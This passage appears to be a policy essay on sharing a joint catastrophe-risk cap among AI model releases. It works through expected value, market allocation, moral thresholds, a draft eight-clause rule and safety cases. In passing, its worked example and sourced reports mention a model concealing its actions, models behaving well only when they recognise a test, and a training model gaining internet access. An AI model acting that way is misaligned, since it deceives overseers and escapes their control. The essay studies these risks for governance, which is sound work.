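| Joint cap, best allowances | 4 restricted, 16 withheld | 240 | 9.6 × 10⁻⁵ |
| Separate cap of 1 × 10⁻⁴ on each | 20 standard | 2,000 | 1.98 × 10⁻³ |
| Expected value, L = 200,000 | 20 monitored | 1,900 | 1.2 × 10⁻³ |
| Expected value, L = 1,000,000 | 20 restricted | 1,200 | 4 × 10⁻⁴ |
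| Lexical priority | 20 withheld | 0 | 2 × 10⁻⁵ |

With separate caps, the company can give all 20 models standard release, which brings the chance of a catastrophe close to 0.2%, about 20 times the joint cap.

A critic of the joint cap could reply that 20 releases also bring 20 times the benefit. If a risk of 1 × 10⁻⁴ is acceptable for 100 units of benefit, then 2 × 10⁻³ is acceptable for 2,000. The best division of the joint cap has a higher expected value than separate caps only if the loss figure L is above about 934,000. The critic is right that a regulator shouldn't apply a figure chosen for one release unchanged to a whole industry. But the people at risk are exposed to the total, and they can't tell from a limit on each release how large the total might become. The regulator should choose the joint cap based on the benefits of all the releases, and then work out the allowances from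 it.

The expected value rule needs no allowances. Expected losses and benefits both add up across releases, so as long as the total risk stays small, the best option for one model is also the best for each of 20 or 200. The number of releases matters only if it changes p, L or B, for example because the twentieth chatbot is less useful than the first.

This simple addition fails when the total is large and the catastrophe can happen only once, as with human extinction. If 10,000 other deployments already create a 63% chance of extinction, one more at 1 × 10⁻⁴ raises the total by only 3.7 × 10⁻⁵, because in most cases the others would have caused extinction anyway. The expected value rule then gives the new risk less weight than it would in a safer world. If extinction would also wipe out the new deployment's benefits, its expected benefits shrink in the same proportion and the choice doesn't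 change. But if the benefits arrive first, the rule permits riskier deployments as the world becomes more dangerous.

Lexical priority needs no allowances either, because it forbids every avoidable addition to the risk, whether it comes from the first release or the twentieth. It would even forbid training the models, because each one adds some risk even if it is never released. Under the joint cap, this background risk limits the company to a hundred models, even if it releases none of them.

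### Putting the risk where it is most useful

Engineers who plan robot movements have studied how to divide a joint cap. *Market-based Risk Allocation for Multi-agent Systems* (Ono and Williams, 2009) illustrates the problem with a racing driver who wants to finish as fast as possible with at most a 0.1% chance of crashing. The best route stays in the middle of the track on the straights and passes close to the wall at the corner, where the same risk saves more time. Spreading the risk evenly along the track would make the driver slower without making a crash less likely.

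The same reasoning applies to two uncrewed aircraft fighting a forest fire. One drops water and the other watches the fire, and the mission fails if either is lost. Both work better at low altitude, but the water carrier gains more from it. The best plan is for the water carrier to fly low, using most of the permitted risk, while the other aircraft stays high.

One way to find such a plan is to start with a rough division and improve it. *Covariance Steering with Optimal Risk Allocation* (2020), a paper on guiding vehicles under uncertainty, describes a method that finds the best plan for a given set of allowances and then compares each allowance with the risk the plan uses. It lowers the allowances that are larger than needed, raises those that limit the plan, and solves the problem again. In the release example, each withheld model uses only 1 × 10⁻⁶ of its 5 × 10⁻⁶ allowance. Cutting sixteen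 of these allowances to 1 × 10⁻⁶ frees 6.4 × 10⁻⁵, enough to raise the other four from 5 × 10⁻⁶ to the 2 × 10⁻⁵ that each needs for restricted release. *Iterative Decomposition of Joint Chance Constraints in OPF* (2020), a paper on electricity grids, also found that adjusting the allowances made plans less needlessly cautious.

Ono and Williams use a market instead. A central program announces a price for risk, and each robot works out how much it wants at that price by minimizing:

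**Its own cost + price × its risk allowance**

If the robots together request more risk than the cap permits, the program raises the price, and if they request less, it lowers the price. When demand equals the cap, each robot has its best allowance. In Ono and Williams's simulations with eight robots, this method took 38 seconds on average, compared with 319 seconds for a single central calculation.

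Each robot in effect follows the expected value rule, with the price in place of the loss figure L. But the price depends on how scarce the permitted risk is, not on how bad a failure would be. If the regulator doubled the cap, the price would usually fall, even though a catastrophe would be just as bad.

The method is guaranteed to find the right price only if total demand changes smoothly with the price, and in the release example it jumps. Just below a price of about 3.16 million units per unit of probability, the company would give all 20 models restricted release, for a total probability of 4 × 10⁻⁴. Just above that price, it would withhold all 20, for a total of 2 × 10⁻⁵. No price leads to exactly four restricted releases, so somebody would have to choose which four models get them, perhaps by drawing lots.

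A price on risk works better when the releases differ. Suppose restricted release is the only alternative to withholding, and its benefit ranges from 41 units for the least useful model to 79 for the most useful, in steps of 2. At a price of 3.8 million units per unit of probability, the added risk of 1.9 × 10⁻⁵ from each release offsets about 72 units of benefit. Only the four most useful models exceed that threshold, and releasing them brings a total benefit of 304 units. Choosing four of the models by lot would bring 240 on average.

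### Equal shares in AI risk modelling

Banerjee and Raju (2026), in *CENTRY*, apply a similar division to a single AI system in operation. Their framework watches the system's behaviour and estimates the risk from three sources: its datasets, its hardware and its models or algorithms. Each source has a risk budget, and the aim is to keep the chance that any of them exceeds its budget over the next T steps below a limit δ. One way to do this is to give every source the same allowance at every step:

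**δ / (3T)**

By Boole's inequality, the total risk stays within δ if the allowances sum to δ and each part stays within its own. Banerjee and Raju describe equal allowances as easy to implement but not necessarily efficient, and recommend them when there is no good reason to favour one source or period. In the release example there is such a reason, because moving risk between the models raises the benefit from 0 to 240 units.

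Equal allowances also become extremely small. With δ at 1 × 10⁻⁴ and daily checks for a year, each allowance is about 9 × 10⁻⁸. The guarantee requires subtracting any estimation error from each allowance, so it is useless if the estimates could be too low by one in 10 million. Checking monthly instead of daily would raise each allowance to about 2.8 × 10⁻⁶, but the system might exceed its budget between checks.

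Banerjee and Raju add a term to the system's total risk for interactions between the three sources. They warn that analysts of complex systems may need to estimate this term instead of assuming it is small. The same warning applies to a group of agents that can do together what none could do alone.

### Sharing the cap among developers

A robot planner can move risk freely among its robots because they all serve the same goal. Competing developers don't share a goal, so somebody has to control the total allowed risk and decide who may use it. A company can do this for its own models but cannot control its rivals' risks, so the task falls to governments. If ten countries each adopted a joint cap of 1 × 10⁻⁴, the worldwide total could reach 1 × 10⁻³, so an effective worldwide cap would need an international agreement.

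Suppose 20 companies have one model each and share a cap of 1 × 10⁻⁴. Even if they all withhold, their models use 2 × 10⁻⁵ of it, so the regulator has 8 × 10⁻⁵ left to give out. If it serves companies in the order they apply, the first can't choose standard release, which would add 9.8 × 10⁻⁵, but can choose monitored release, which adds 5.9 × 10⁻⁵. The second can choose restricted release, and the other 18 must withhold. The public gets 155 units of benefit instead of the 240 it could have had.

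Giving the largest allowance to the first applicant may have worse effects than the loss of benefit. It gives companies a reason to apply before they have finished testing. They may also claim more allowance than they need, to keep it from a competitor. A regulator could reduce both problems by considering all the year's applications together and taking back unused allowances.

Equal allowances remove the race, but none of the 20 companies could then release anything. Equal allowances also encourage a company to split into several smaller ones, each with its own allowance, just as a developer under a separate cap gains by dividing one act into two. To prevent this, companies under common ownership would have to share one allowance.

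New entrants make any division harder. If the existing companies keep the whole cap, no newcomer can release a model, however safe or useful it is, and the cap protects established companies from competition. If the regulator redivides the cap whenever a company joins, existing companies might have to withdraw products their customers depend on. Holding back 2 × 10⁻⁵ for newcomers would leave room for one more company to make a restricted release. The existing companies would then have 8 × 10⁻⁵, enough for three restricted releases instead of four, so the reserve would mean losing 60 units in a year when no newcomer appeared.

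Letting allowances expire every year would give newcomers a regular chance to compete for them. But a company can't withdraw weights it has already published, so their risk would continue after its allowance expired. At 3 × 10⁻⁵ a year each, three published models would take up most of every annual cap for as long as the risk lasted. A regulator should count that risk against future caps before it approves publication. Otherwise the first few companies to publish could use up the allowance that later companies would need.

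An auction would put a price on risk, as in the robot market, and could include newcomers. However, companies would bid according to their expected profits, not the public benefit. A company that expects to earn 50 units from a release worth 60 to society would outbid one that expects to earn 10 from a release worth 100. A company that reported half its true risk would need only half the allowance, so an auction of AI risk would depend on independent estimates. Ono and Williams's market avoids this problem because the robots' designers programmed them to serve a common goal.

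### Permitted separately, forbidden together

Dividing a joint cap also raises the moral question of whether other releases can make an otherwise permissible release wrong. If a cap of 1 × 10⁻⁴ covers everything a developer does, the developer may make either of two standard releases but not both, because together they have a catastrophe probability of 1.98 × 10⁻⁴.

Huemer argues that this conflicts with a principle he calls "Two Rights Don't Make a Wrong". If doing A is appropriate whether or not one does B, and doing B is appropriate whether or not one does A, then doing both should be appropriate. The phrase "whether or not" excludes cases where the acts interfere. For example, cutting either the red wire or the blue wire might make a bomb safe, while cutting both would set it off. Cutting the red wire is then appropriate only if one leaves the blue wire alone, so the principle doesn't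 apply.

A defender of the joint cap can say the same about the two releases. The second is permissible only if the developer doesn't make the first, because the first uses up nearly all the permitted risk. Huemer considers this reply plausible for two acts but not for a large number. Suppose a court may not accept more than a 5% risk of punishing an innocent person, and it convicts only when the chance of innocence is below a thousandth of that, or 1 in 20,000. Over a million convictions, it could punish about 50 innocent people. If the 5% limit applied to all the trials together, almost no large society could have a criminal justice system.

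This objection is strong for courts, because most people accept that a good justice system will sometimes make mistakes. It is weaker for AI catastrophes, because few people would think it absurd to stop a series of useful releases before they made thousands of deaths almost certain. The analogy does show that a joint cap becomes unreasonable if the severity line is too low. Zero tolerance for even small AI accidents would rule out AI, just as Huemer's limit rules out courts.

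His next objection is that a cap seems unfair to defendants whether or not it counts other people's acts. If it does, a jury would need stronger evidence of guilt each time another jury convicted a defendant. If it doesn't, the standard depends on who is on the jury. Jurors who have never served might need to be 95% sure, while jurors who have already convicted somebody with a 4% chance of innocence would have to be 99% sure. In the AI case, the burden falls on companies that want to sell a product, and governments often set limits that leave latecomers with less, such as fishing quotas. A company has a weaker complaint than a defendant, provided the rules for dividing the total are fair.

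Tarsney defends thresholds in the opposite way, by denying that the total matters. Under a principle he calls Minimalism, a moral theory judges each choice separately, and a combination of choices is permissible if each choice in it is. He argues that this fits how absolute duties work. Someone with a duty not to lie shouldn't lie today even to avoid telling five equally bad lies later, so the duty applies to the present choice, not to a lifetime total.

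Tarsney suggests deciding what counts as one choice by asking how many things a person can control independently. He imagines a machine with four buttons. The first sends a friend a white lie about his haircut, the second steals $1,000 from a corporation for charity, the third does both and the fourth does neither. The person presses only one button but makes two choices, whether to lie and whether to steal.

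Tarsney tests this view with a series of cases that seem hard to tell apart. Someone may take a 1% risk of killing an innocent person to save ten others. If so, a thousand people in different places may each take such a risk. One person may then take a thousand such risks over a lifetime, or all at once, or by pressing a single button. Together, these risks carry about a 99.996% chance of killing at least one innocent person. A few more small steps lead to the conclusion that it is permissible to kill ten known innocent people for certain to save 10,000, which an absolutist denies.

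The absolutist has to reject one of the steps. Tarsney sees no reasonable way to stop at the thousand separate people. Stopping at one person who takes a thousand risks would give each person a lifetime "moral risk budget", so a risk might be permissible for one person and forbidden for another who had used up more of theirs. He finds this implausible too, and prefers to stop where the thousand choices become a single choice, although he admits that this has strange results.

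A joint cap is the kind of budget that Tarsney finds implausible. But his view leads to separate caps, and their result seems worse for a regulator. With a cap of 1 × 10⁻⁴ on each release, a regulator could approve 10,000 releases with a total risk of 63% but would have to forbid a single release with a risk of 0.011%. One can reasonably reject a lifetime budget as an account of personal guilt and still use an annual one to protect the public. To refuse a company, the regulator only has to show that another release would take the total risk too high, not that the company is morally worse than the one it approved in January.

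### One system or the whole fleet

The number of cases can also change how much caution seems reasonable. In *Risk Imposition by Artificial Agents*, Thoma (2022) asks whom an AI system acts for when it takes a risk. It might act for an individual user, such as the owner of a self-driving car, or for a designer or regulator who controls how thousands of systems behave.

In one of Thoma's examples, a self-driving car approaches a pedestrian who is stumbling at the side of the road. The car has a 0.3% chance of killing the pedestrian if it stays in its lane, and a 0.1% chance of killing two people in another car if it changes lanes. Changing lanes has fewer expected deaths (0.002 compared with 0.003), but many drivers would stay in lane to rule out killing two people. Thoma thinks this caution is neither irrational nor immoral in a single case.

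A designer who must settle 100,000 such cases at once can expect 300 deaths if the cars stay in lane and 200 if they change lanes. If the cases are independent, the chance that changing lanes kills more than 250 people is only about 0.7%. Thoma concludes that the designer should minimize expected deaths, because this is almost certain to save lives overall. Someone who judges the whole fleet should therefore follow the expected value rule, even if individual users would reasonably be more cautious.

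The argument depends on the risks being independent. In another of her examples, a computer chooses which of two accidents a rescue team should attend. The team can save one person for certain at the first, or have a 50% chance of saving three at the second. Over 100 independent cases, always choosing the second saves 150 people on average and has less than a 0.5% chance of saving fewer than 100. But suppose there is a 50% chance of a software fault that would make all the risky rescues fail. The choice is then between saving 100 people for certain and a 50% chance of saving 300, so repetition has raised the stakes without making the result more predictable.

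Rare catastrophes don't average out in a useful time either. At 20 monitored releases a year, a catastrophe would happen about once in 830 years. A policy also isn't justified just because it will almost certainly turn out better. Twenty unfiltered releases would have a 99.2% chance of beating 20 withheld models, because that is the chance of avoiding a catastrophe, however large L is. The case for expected value therefore has to rest on the claim that people should weigh a rare disaster in proportion to its probability, which supporters of a cap dispute.

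Thoma makes a better case for judging the fleet as a whole when setting limits. A customer who runs one copy of a model with a risk of 1 × 10⁻⁷ may reasonably treat that risk as negligible. The developer that supplies 10,000 copies is choosing a total risk of up to 1 × 10⁻³, and only the developer can change the weights that all the copies share. Thoma points out that it can be unfair to hold people responsible for a choice that makes sense only from someone else's position. The developer should therefore be responsible for the fleet's total risk and for any shared flaw, and customers for the risk they add through their own use.

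## Writing and reviewing a complete rule

A rule built around a cap needs at least eight clauses, and some problems appear only when somebody applies them all together. The draft below is for the company with 20 models and a joint cap of 1 × 10⁻⁴. One unit of benefit is again worth $10 million.

1. Event: A catastrophe is an event that kills at least 5,000 people or causes at least $200 billion of damage, and in which one of the company's models plays a material part.
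2. Period: The cap covers one calendar year. A released model counts for a full twelve months, however late in the year the company releases it. If the company cannot withdraw a release, all its future risk counts at once.
3. Total risk: The catastrophe probabilities of all the company's models, released or withheld, must add up to no more than 1 × 10⁻⁴. The total includes an estimate for models acting together.
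4. Evidence: The regulator chooses three panels of experts before any of them starts work, and the average of their mean estimates counts. Each panel assumes at least a 10% chance of an undiscovered flaw, unless the company has evidence for a lower figure.
5. Allowances: Before the year begins, the company publishes an allowance for each model. It may later move unused allowance between models if it publishes its reasons.
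6. Duty to reduce further: The company takes every available precaution, including withholding a model, unless the benefit lost is more than three times the expected loss avoided. The loss figure L is 1,000,000 units, and users' benefits count.
7. New evidence: Before each release, the company runs every test on the regulator's list. If a finding could raise a model's probability by a tenth or more, the release waits while the panels revise their estimates. Past risk keeps its original estimate, unless the company hid or ignored evidence.
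8. Breach: If the total exceeds the cap, the company tells the regulator within 24 hours, stops new releases and withdraws models until the total is back within the cap. If that is impossible, it takes the options with the lowest total probability.

### Choices behind the wording

The event clause uses numbers because verbal descriptions are hard to apply consistently. One developer's framework, quoted in *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks*, describes a catastrophic outcome as having "large scale, devastating, and potentially irreversible harmful effects". Two reviewers could easily disagree about whether an accident with 2,000 deaths qualifies.

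The period clause counts too much risk for a model released in December, but without it a company could release a dangerous model in the last weeks of the year and use almost none of that year's allowance.

Withheld models count because somebody could steal them. OpenAI's *Frontier Governance Framework* is narrower. Its risk assessments apply to externally deployed models, and to internal use only in some cases, where the risk comes from models getting around oversight. A cap with that scope would leave out most of the risk from the 16 models the example company withholds.

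Many AI developers measure only the risk a model adds, and Ziosi and colleagues find that they use inconsistent baselines, so one company's figure may not be comparable with another's. When the operator of a nuclear plant wants to change its design or procedures, the US regulator, the NRC, asks the operator to assess both how often the whole plant would suffer core damage or a large early release of radioactive material, and how much the change adds to each frequency. The analysis must also include earlier changes. The draft caps total risk, but the company still needs to estimate the added risk to apply clause 6.

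Clause 4's default chance of a flaw quantifies the safety margin that companies must include under the EU's Code of Practice. CSET, a research centre at Georgetown University, points out that the Code also helps by making companies define their acceptable level of risk in advance, so they can't adjust it just before a release. Publishing the allowances before the year begins has the same purpose.

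Clause 7 applies to preliminary findings because waiting for certainty could take too long. In August 2026, OpenAI's *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* cited "preliminary evidence" about its Astra model as one of two developments that showed the growing risks. OpenAI's practice also offers precedents for the breach clause. OpenAI expects its staff to pause an activity if they can't establish within 30 minutes that a serious alert is false, according to Help Net Security's *OpenAI puts major frontier AI training run on hold over cyber risks* (2026). After a model in training gained limited internet access in September, OpenAI stopped training and evaluating its most capable models for 11 days, as the Chinese technology site IT之家's *OpenAI 自曝模型失控险情* reports. OpenAI has since built a control that can halt a research model's output within 35 seconds. Stopping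 a released product takes longer because customers may depend on it, so a company should plan withdrawals in advance.

### One year under the rule

Suppose the company plans restricted releases of four models, for medicine, law, chemistry and coding, and withholds the other 16. Each restricted release has a catastrophe probability of 1 × 10⁻⁵ if its safeguards are sound and 1.1 × 10⁻⁴ if they have an undiscovered flaw. With the default 10% chance of a flaw, the mean probability is 2 × 10⁻⁵. For simplicity, suppose also that the panels put the risk of models acting together at practically zero.

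| Month | Decision | Probability charged | Left under the cap |
|---|---|---|---|
| January | Withhold 16 models | 1.6 × 10⁻⁵ | 8.4 × 10⁻⁵ |
| February | Release the medical model | 2 × 10⁻⁵ | 6.4 × 10⁻⁵ |
| April | Release the legal model | 2 × 10⁻⁵ | 4.4 × 10⁻⁵ |
| June | Withhold the chemistry model | 1 × 10⁻⁶ | 4.3 × 10⁻⁵ |
| August | Release the coding model | 2 × 10⁻⁵ | 2.3 × 10⁻⁵ |

In June, tests suggest that the chemistry model may sometimes conceal what it is doing. The panels raise their estimate of its chance of a flaw from 10% to 40%, which raises its estimated catastrophe probability from 2 × 10⁻⁵ to 5 × 10⁻⁵. Only 4.4 × 10⁻⁵ remains for the chemistry and coding models together, so the chemistry model would not fit even if the company gave up the coding model.

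If the same evidence had arrived in January, the cap alone would have allowed the company to release the chemistry model, because 8.4 × 10⁻⁵ of the permitted probability was still available. The duty to reduce risk further, which works like ALARP, requires the company to withhold the model in either month. Releasing it would add 4.9 × 10⁻⁵ to the probability of catastrophe, an expected loss of 49 units, and the benefit of 60 units is less than three times that loss (147 units).

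By September the company has 2.3 × 10⁻⁵ left and wants to release a translation model instead. This would add 1.9 × 10⁻⁵, which fits under the cap. The expected loss is 19 units, and three times that is 57. The company may release the model if it is worth 60 units, like the others, but must withhold it and leave the allowance unused if it is worth only 50. The second case seems more likely, since the company presumably chose its most useful models first. Under a plain cap, the company would release the model in both cases.

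The expected value rule at the same L would permit all these releases, including the chemistry model after the bad news, because 60 units of benefit exceed an expected loss of 49. Under lexical priority, the company would again have withheld all 20 models.

If the chemistry model's suspected flaw came from a training method that the medical and legal models share, the company could exceed its cap. Suppose it released the medical model on 1 February and the legal model on 1 April, and the panels raise the estimate for both to an annual rate of 5 × 10⁻⁵ on 1 June. The old estimates still apply to the months before June, so the twelve-month totals become about 4 × 10⁻⁵ for the medical model and 4.5 × 10⁻⁵ for the legal one. Adding 1.8 × 10⁻⁵ for the 18 withheld models brings the company's total to 1.03 × 10⁻⁴, just over the cap.

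The company can get back within the cap by withdrawing only one of the two models. But both now fail the same comparison the chemistry model did, so the duty to reduce further requires the company to withdraw both. This is the better result, because the models are equally dangerous and the second stays within the cap only because the first was withdrawn.

### When the rule turns into lexical priority

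A writer who wants to be careful may combine a strict standard of evidence with small allowances. Each sounds reasonable alone. Together they can forbid every release, because the allowance falls below anything that testing can support. If the company had to prove each probability at 95% confidence through failure-free trials alone, the 3/n bound would require the following numbers:

| Allowance | Where it comes from | Failure-free trials needed |
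|---|---|---|
| 1 × 10⁻⁴ | The whole cap for one model | About 30,000 |
| 2 × 10⁻⁵ | One restricted release | About 150,000 |
| 5 × 10⁻⁶ | An equal share for each of 20 models | About 600,000 |
| 1 × 10⁻⁶ | One withheld model | About 3 million |

Each trial would have to represent a full year of use, so even the withheld models would fail this standard. The company would then have to follow the last sentence of the breach clause, which again amounts to lexical priority.

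The draft's standard of evidence is milder, but it can cause the same problem. The default 10% chance of a flaw adds 10% of 1.1 × 10⁻⁴, or 1.1 × 10⁻⁵, to the probability that a restricted release causes a catastrophe. If all 20 models had equal allowances of 5 × 10⁻⁶, every restricted release would fail with this default, even if the company proved that a model without a flaw carried no risk. To pass, the company would need evidence that the chance of a flaw was below about 4.5%.

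The writer can check for this in advance by comparing the smallest allowance with the lowest probability that the evidence clause could support. If the allowance is lower, unequal allowances are the best remedy to try first, because they leave the total cap unchanged. If they don't help, the writer has to raise the cap, accept weaker evidence or admit that the rule is a ban.

### Tests for a reviewer

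A reviewer can find many of the remaining problems by changing one part of the rule at a time and seeing how the decisions change.

The easiest change is to move the cap slightly. Raising it by 10% changes nothing in the original plan, because a fifth restricted release still wouldn't fit. Lowering it by 10% leaves room for only three releases and cuts the benefit from 240 units to 180. Because this drop is so large, the writer needs either a good argument for the exact cap or a band around it in which the regulator uses judgment.

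The reviewer should vary the other numbers too. If the loss figure, L, rises by 10% to 1,100,000, three times the expected loss from a restricted release is 62.7 units, which exceeds the benefit of 60, so the duty forbids all four planned releases. The draft is therefore much more sensitive to L than to the cap, which its writer may not have intended. Replacing the fixed factor of three with one that is lower for less risky releases, as HSE suggests for workplaces, would make it less likely that a small rise in L forbids every release.

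Splitting or merging releases should not change the total risk counted. Suppose a regulator exempts any release below 1 × 10⁻⁶ to save paperwork. The company could then avoid review by dividing one restricted release into 25 regional launches of 8 × 10⁻⁷ each. A principle quoted in an NRC staff paper (1997) would prevent this by requiring that increases in risk "and their cumulative effect" be small. The company also should not be able to halve the risk counted for a flaw in shared weights just by relabelling two products as one release, when the same customers will use both.

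A free, perfect test for flaws would show whether companies gain or lose by learning more. A company with one model that already passes has a 10% chance of losing 60 units, so the test is worth −6 units to it. The company with 20 models has more to gain, because a clean result cuts a restricted release's probability of catastrophe from 2 × 10⁻⁵ to 1 × 10⁻⁵. If flaws are independent, about 18 models should pass, and the company could release eight of them with a total probability of 9.2 × 10⁻⁵. Its benefit would double from 240 units to 480. A joint cap can therefore encourage testing when several models compete for the same allowance. Small companies don't have this incentive, so compulsory tests matter most for them.

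Replacing the mean with a 95% upper bound shows how much a decision depends on poorly understood dangers. For a restricted release, the estimate rises from 2 × 10⁻⁵ to 1.1 × 10⁻⁴, because the 10% chance of a flaw is larger than the 5% that the bound leaves out. That release alone would then exceed the entire cap. The increase gives the reviewer a reason to ask for better evidence about flaws, though it doesn't prove that the release is too dangerous. If the company could show that the chance of a flaw was only 4%, the mean would fall to 1.4 × 10⁻⁵ and the upper bound to 1 × 10⁻⁵.

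Finally, the reviewer can look for estimates that cluster just below the limit. Suppose a regulator fixed 40 allowances before the panels began work, and 30 of the estimates came out no more than 5% below the allowance. If estimates are typically wrong by a factor of two, only about one in 40 should fall in a range that narrow, even if every release had the same true probability. Either the companies have adjusted their products to use up the allowance, or somebody has adjusted the estimates. A new panel that hasn't seen the allowances could help show which. If its estimates average close to the allowance, it's more likely that the companies adjusted their products, and the duty to reduce risk further is too weak. If they are much higher, the reviewer should suspect the original estimates.

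### The cap in a safety case

A safety case is a structured argument, backed by evidence, that a system is acceptably safe to use in a particular setting. Feakins, Habli and Morgan (2026) note in *Clear, Compelling Arguments* that safety-critical industries have long used safety cases. *Safety cases for frontier AI* (2024) takes "safe enough" to mean that a system does not pose unacceptable risk. A cap can define "acceptably safe" by specifying which risks are unacceptable.

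For the draft rule, the safety case's main claim would be that the company's total catastrophe probability is at most 1 × 10⁻⁴ and that it has taken every further precaution required. The supporting claims would be that the list of dangers is complete enough, that each estimate follows from the evidence, that the sum counts shared causes correctly, and that every precaution the company rejected would have cost too much. A critic could then dispute one claim without disputing the whole argument.

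On 28 September 2026, OpenAI's *Towards safety cases for frontier AI training* argued that developers should have to produce structured safety documentation before continuing any frontier reinforcement learning run, the stage of training in which a model learns from rewards. Ideally, this documentation would amount to a safety case, which OpenAI called an "aspirational north star". OpenAI acknowledged that it would be hard to make safety cases as rigorous for AI as they are for aviation or nuclear power, because each new level of capability brings new complexity. Its early guidelines cover technical safeguards, operations and incident investigation.

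The guidelines do not cover internal and external deployment, according to The Indian Express' *How OpenAI plans to make training AI models safer*, so a cap placed in them would apply only to training. They also recommend tracking whether models recognize that they are being tested, with thresholds for blocking. This matters for the evidence clause because if a model behaves well only when it recognizes a test, a thousand clean results are weak evidence of how it behaves in use. The panels should then assume a higher chance of a flaw.

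In *Astra 6.1 Pulled As Insufficiently Aligned*, the blogger thezvi lists the guidelines' main headings, which include dissents, senior approval, the ability to pause or reverse a run, and the completeness of residual risks. A cap would fit best under residual risk, the risk that remains after all the safeguards. But thezvi worries about relying on a list of known risks, and doubts that following all the guidelines would be an adequate safety case for a sufficiently advanced system. In the draft rule, the default chance of a flaw has to be large enough to cover dangers nobody has thought of.

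According to IT之家's *OpenAI 提出前沿 AI 训练安全指导原则*, several senior managers should review each safety case, and any of them should be able to veto the run. A cap should not weaken these vetoes. If the chief scientist distrusts an estimate of 9 × 10⁻⁵, they should be able to veto the run even though the estimate is below a cap of 1 × 10⁻⁴. However, all the reviewers work for the developer, and thezvi would add board members and technical staff. An outside regulator would be even more independent.

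By November 2026, OpenAI had introduced safety cases and required a safety review before a model could move to the next stage, according to its *Managing frontier AI risk* (2026). The stages are research, internal deployment and external deployment. Reviewers at each stage could compare the latest estimate of the model's catastrophe risk with what remains under the cap. Training would need its own allowance. Otherwise, a company could use up much of the cap before anyone considered a release.

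A cap could be one of the "systemic risk acceptance criteria" that the European Commission's Code of Practice requires companies to specify. If a risk is unacceptable, they must add safeguards and repeat the assessment from the beginning. They must also log changes to their written framework, so the EU's AI Office could see whether a company had raised its cap shortly before a release. The Code also calls for lighter tests at chosen points, such as when a company gives more users access, and the draft's new evidence clause could use the same points.

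Recent proposals for US law could include a cap but don't. Amodei's proposal would require companies to assess risks before training or internally deploying advanced models, and to meet minimum safety thresholds before advancing those models further, according to Common Dreams' *As Anthropic CEO Calls for AI Slowdown* (2026). OpenAI's leaders have proposed shared limits on capability, and companies would have to prove that their safeguards are sufficient before a model passes each limit. InfoCom's *Η OpenAI προτείνει όρια και δικλίδες ασφαλείας για την υπερνοημοσύνη* (2026) reports that this proposal would base the limits partly on how well a model predicts text, and that outsiders cannot verify the figures OpenAI has published. A cap could define "sufficient" at each limit, but applying it would require independent estimates of risk as well as verified measurements of capability.

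Nuclear regulation suggests how heavily a regulator should rely on the estimated probability. The NRC expects a more thorough risk analysis the more a decision depends on it, and its staff judge the entire application, not only the risk figures. An operator must also show that a change preserves safety margins and doesn't weaken protection against a single cause disabling several safeguards. Operators may not rely too heavily on procedures to replace safety features built into the plant. An AI regulator could apply the same principle to a developer that wants to remove a filter and rely on staff to catch misuse. Even if the estimated probability stayed below the cap, the developer would have to show that the staff could do the filter's job and would not fail for the same reasons as the remaining safeguards.
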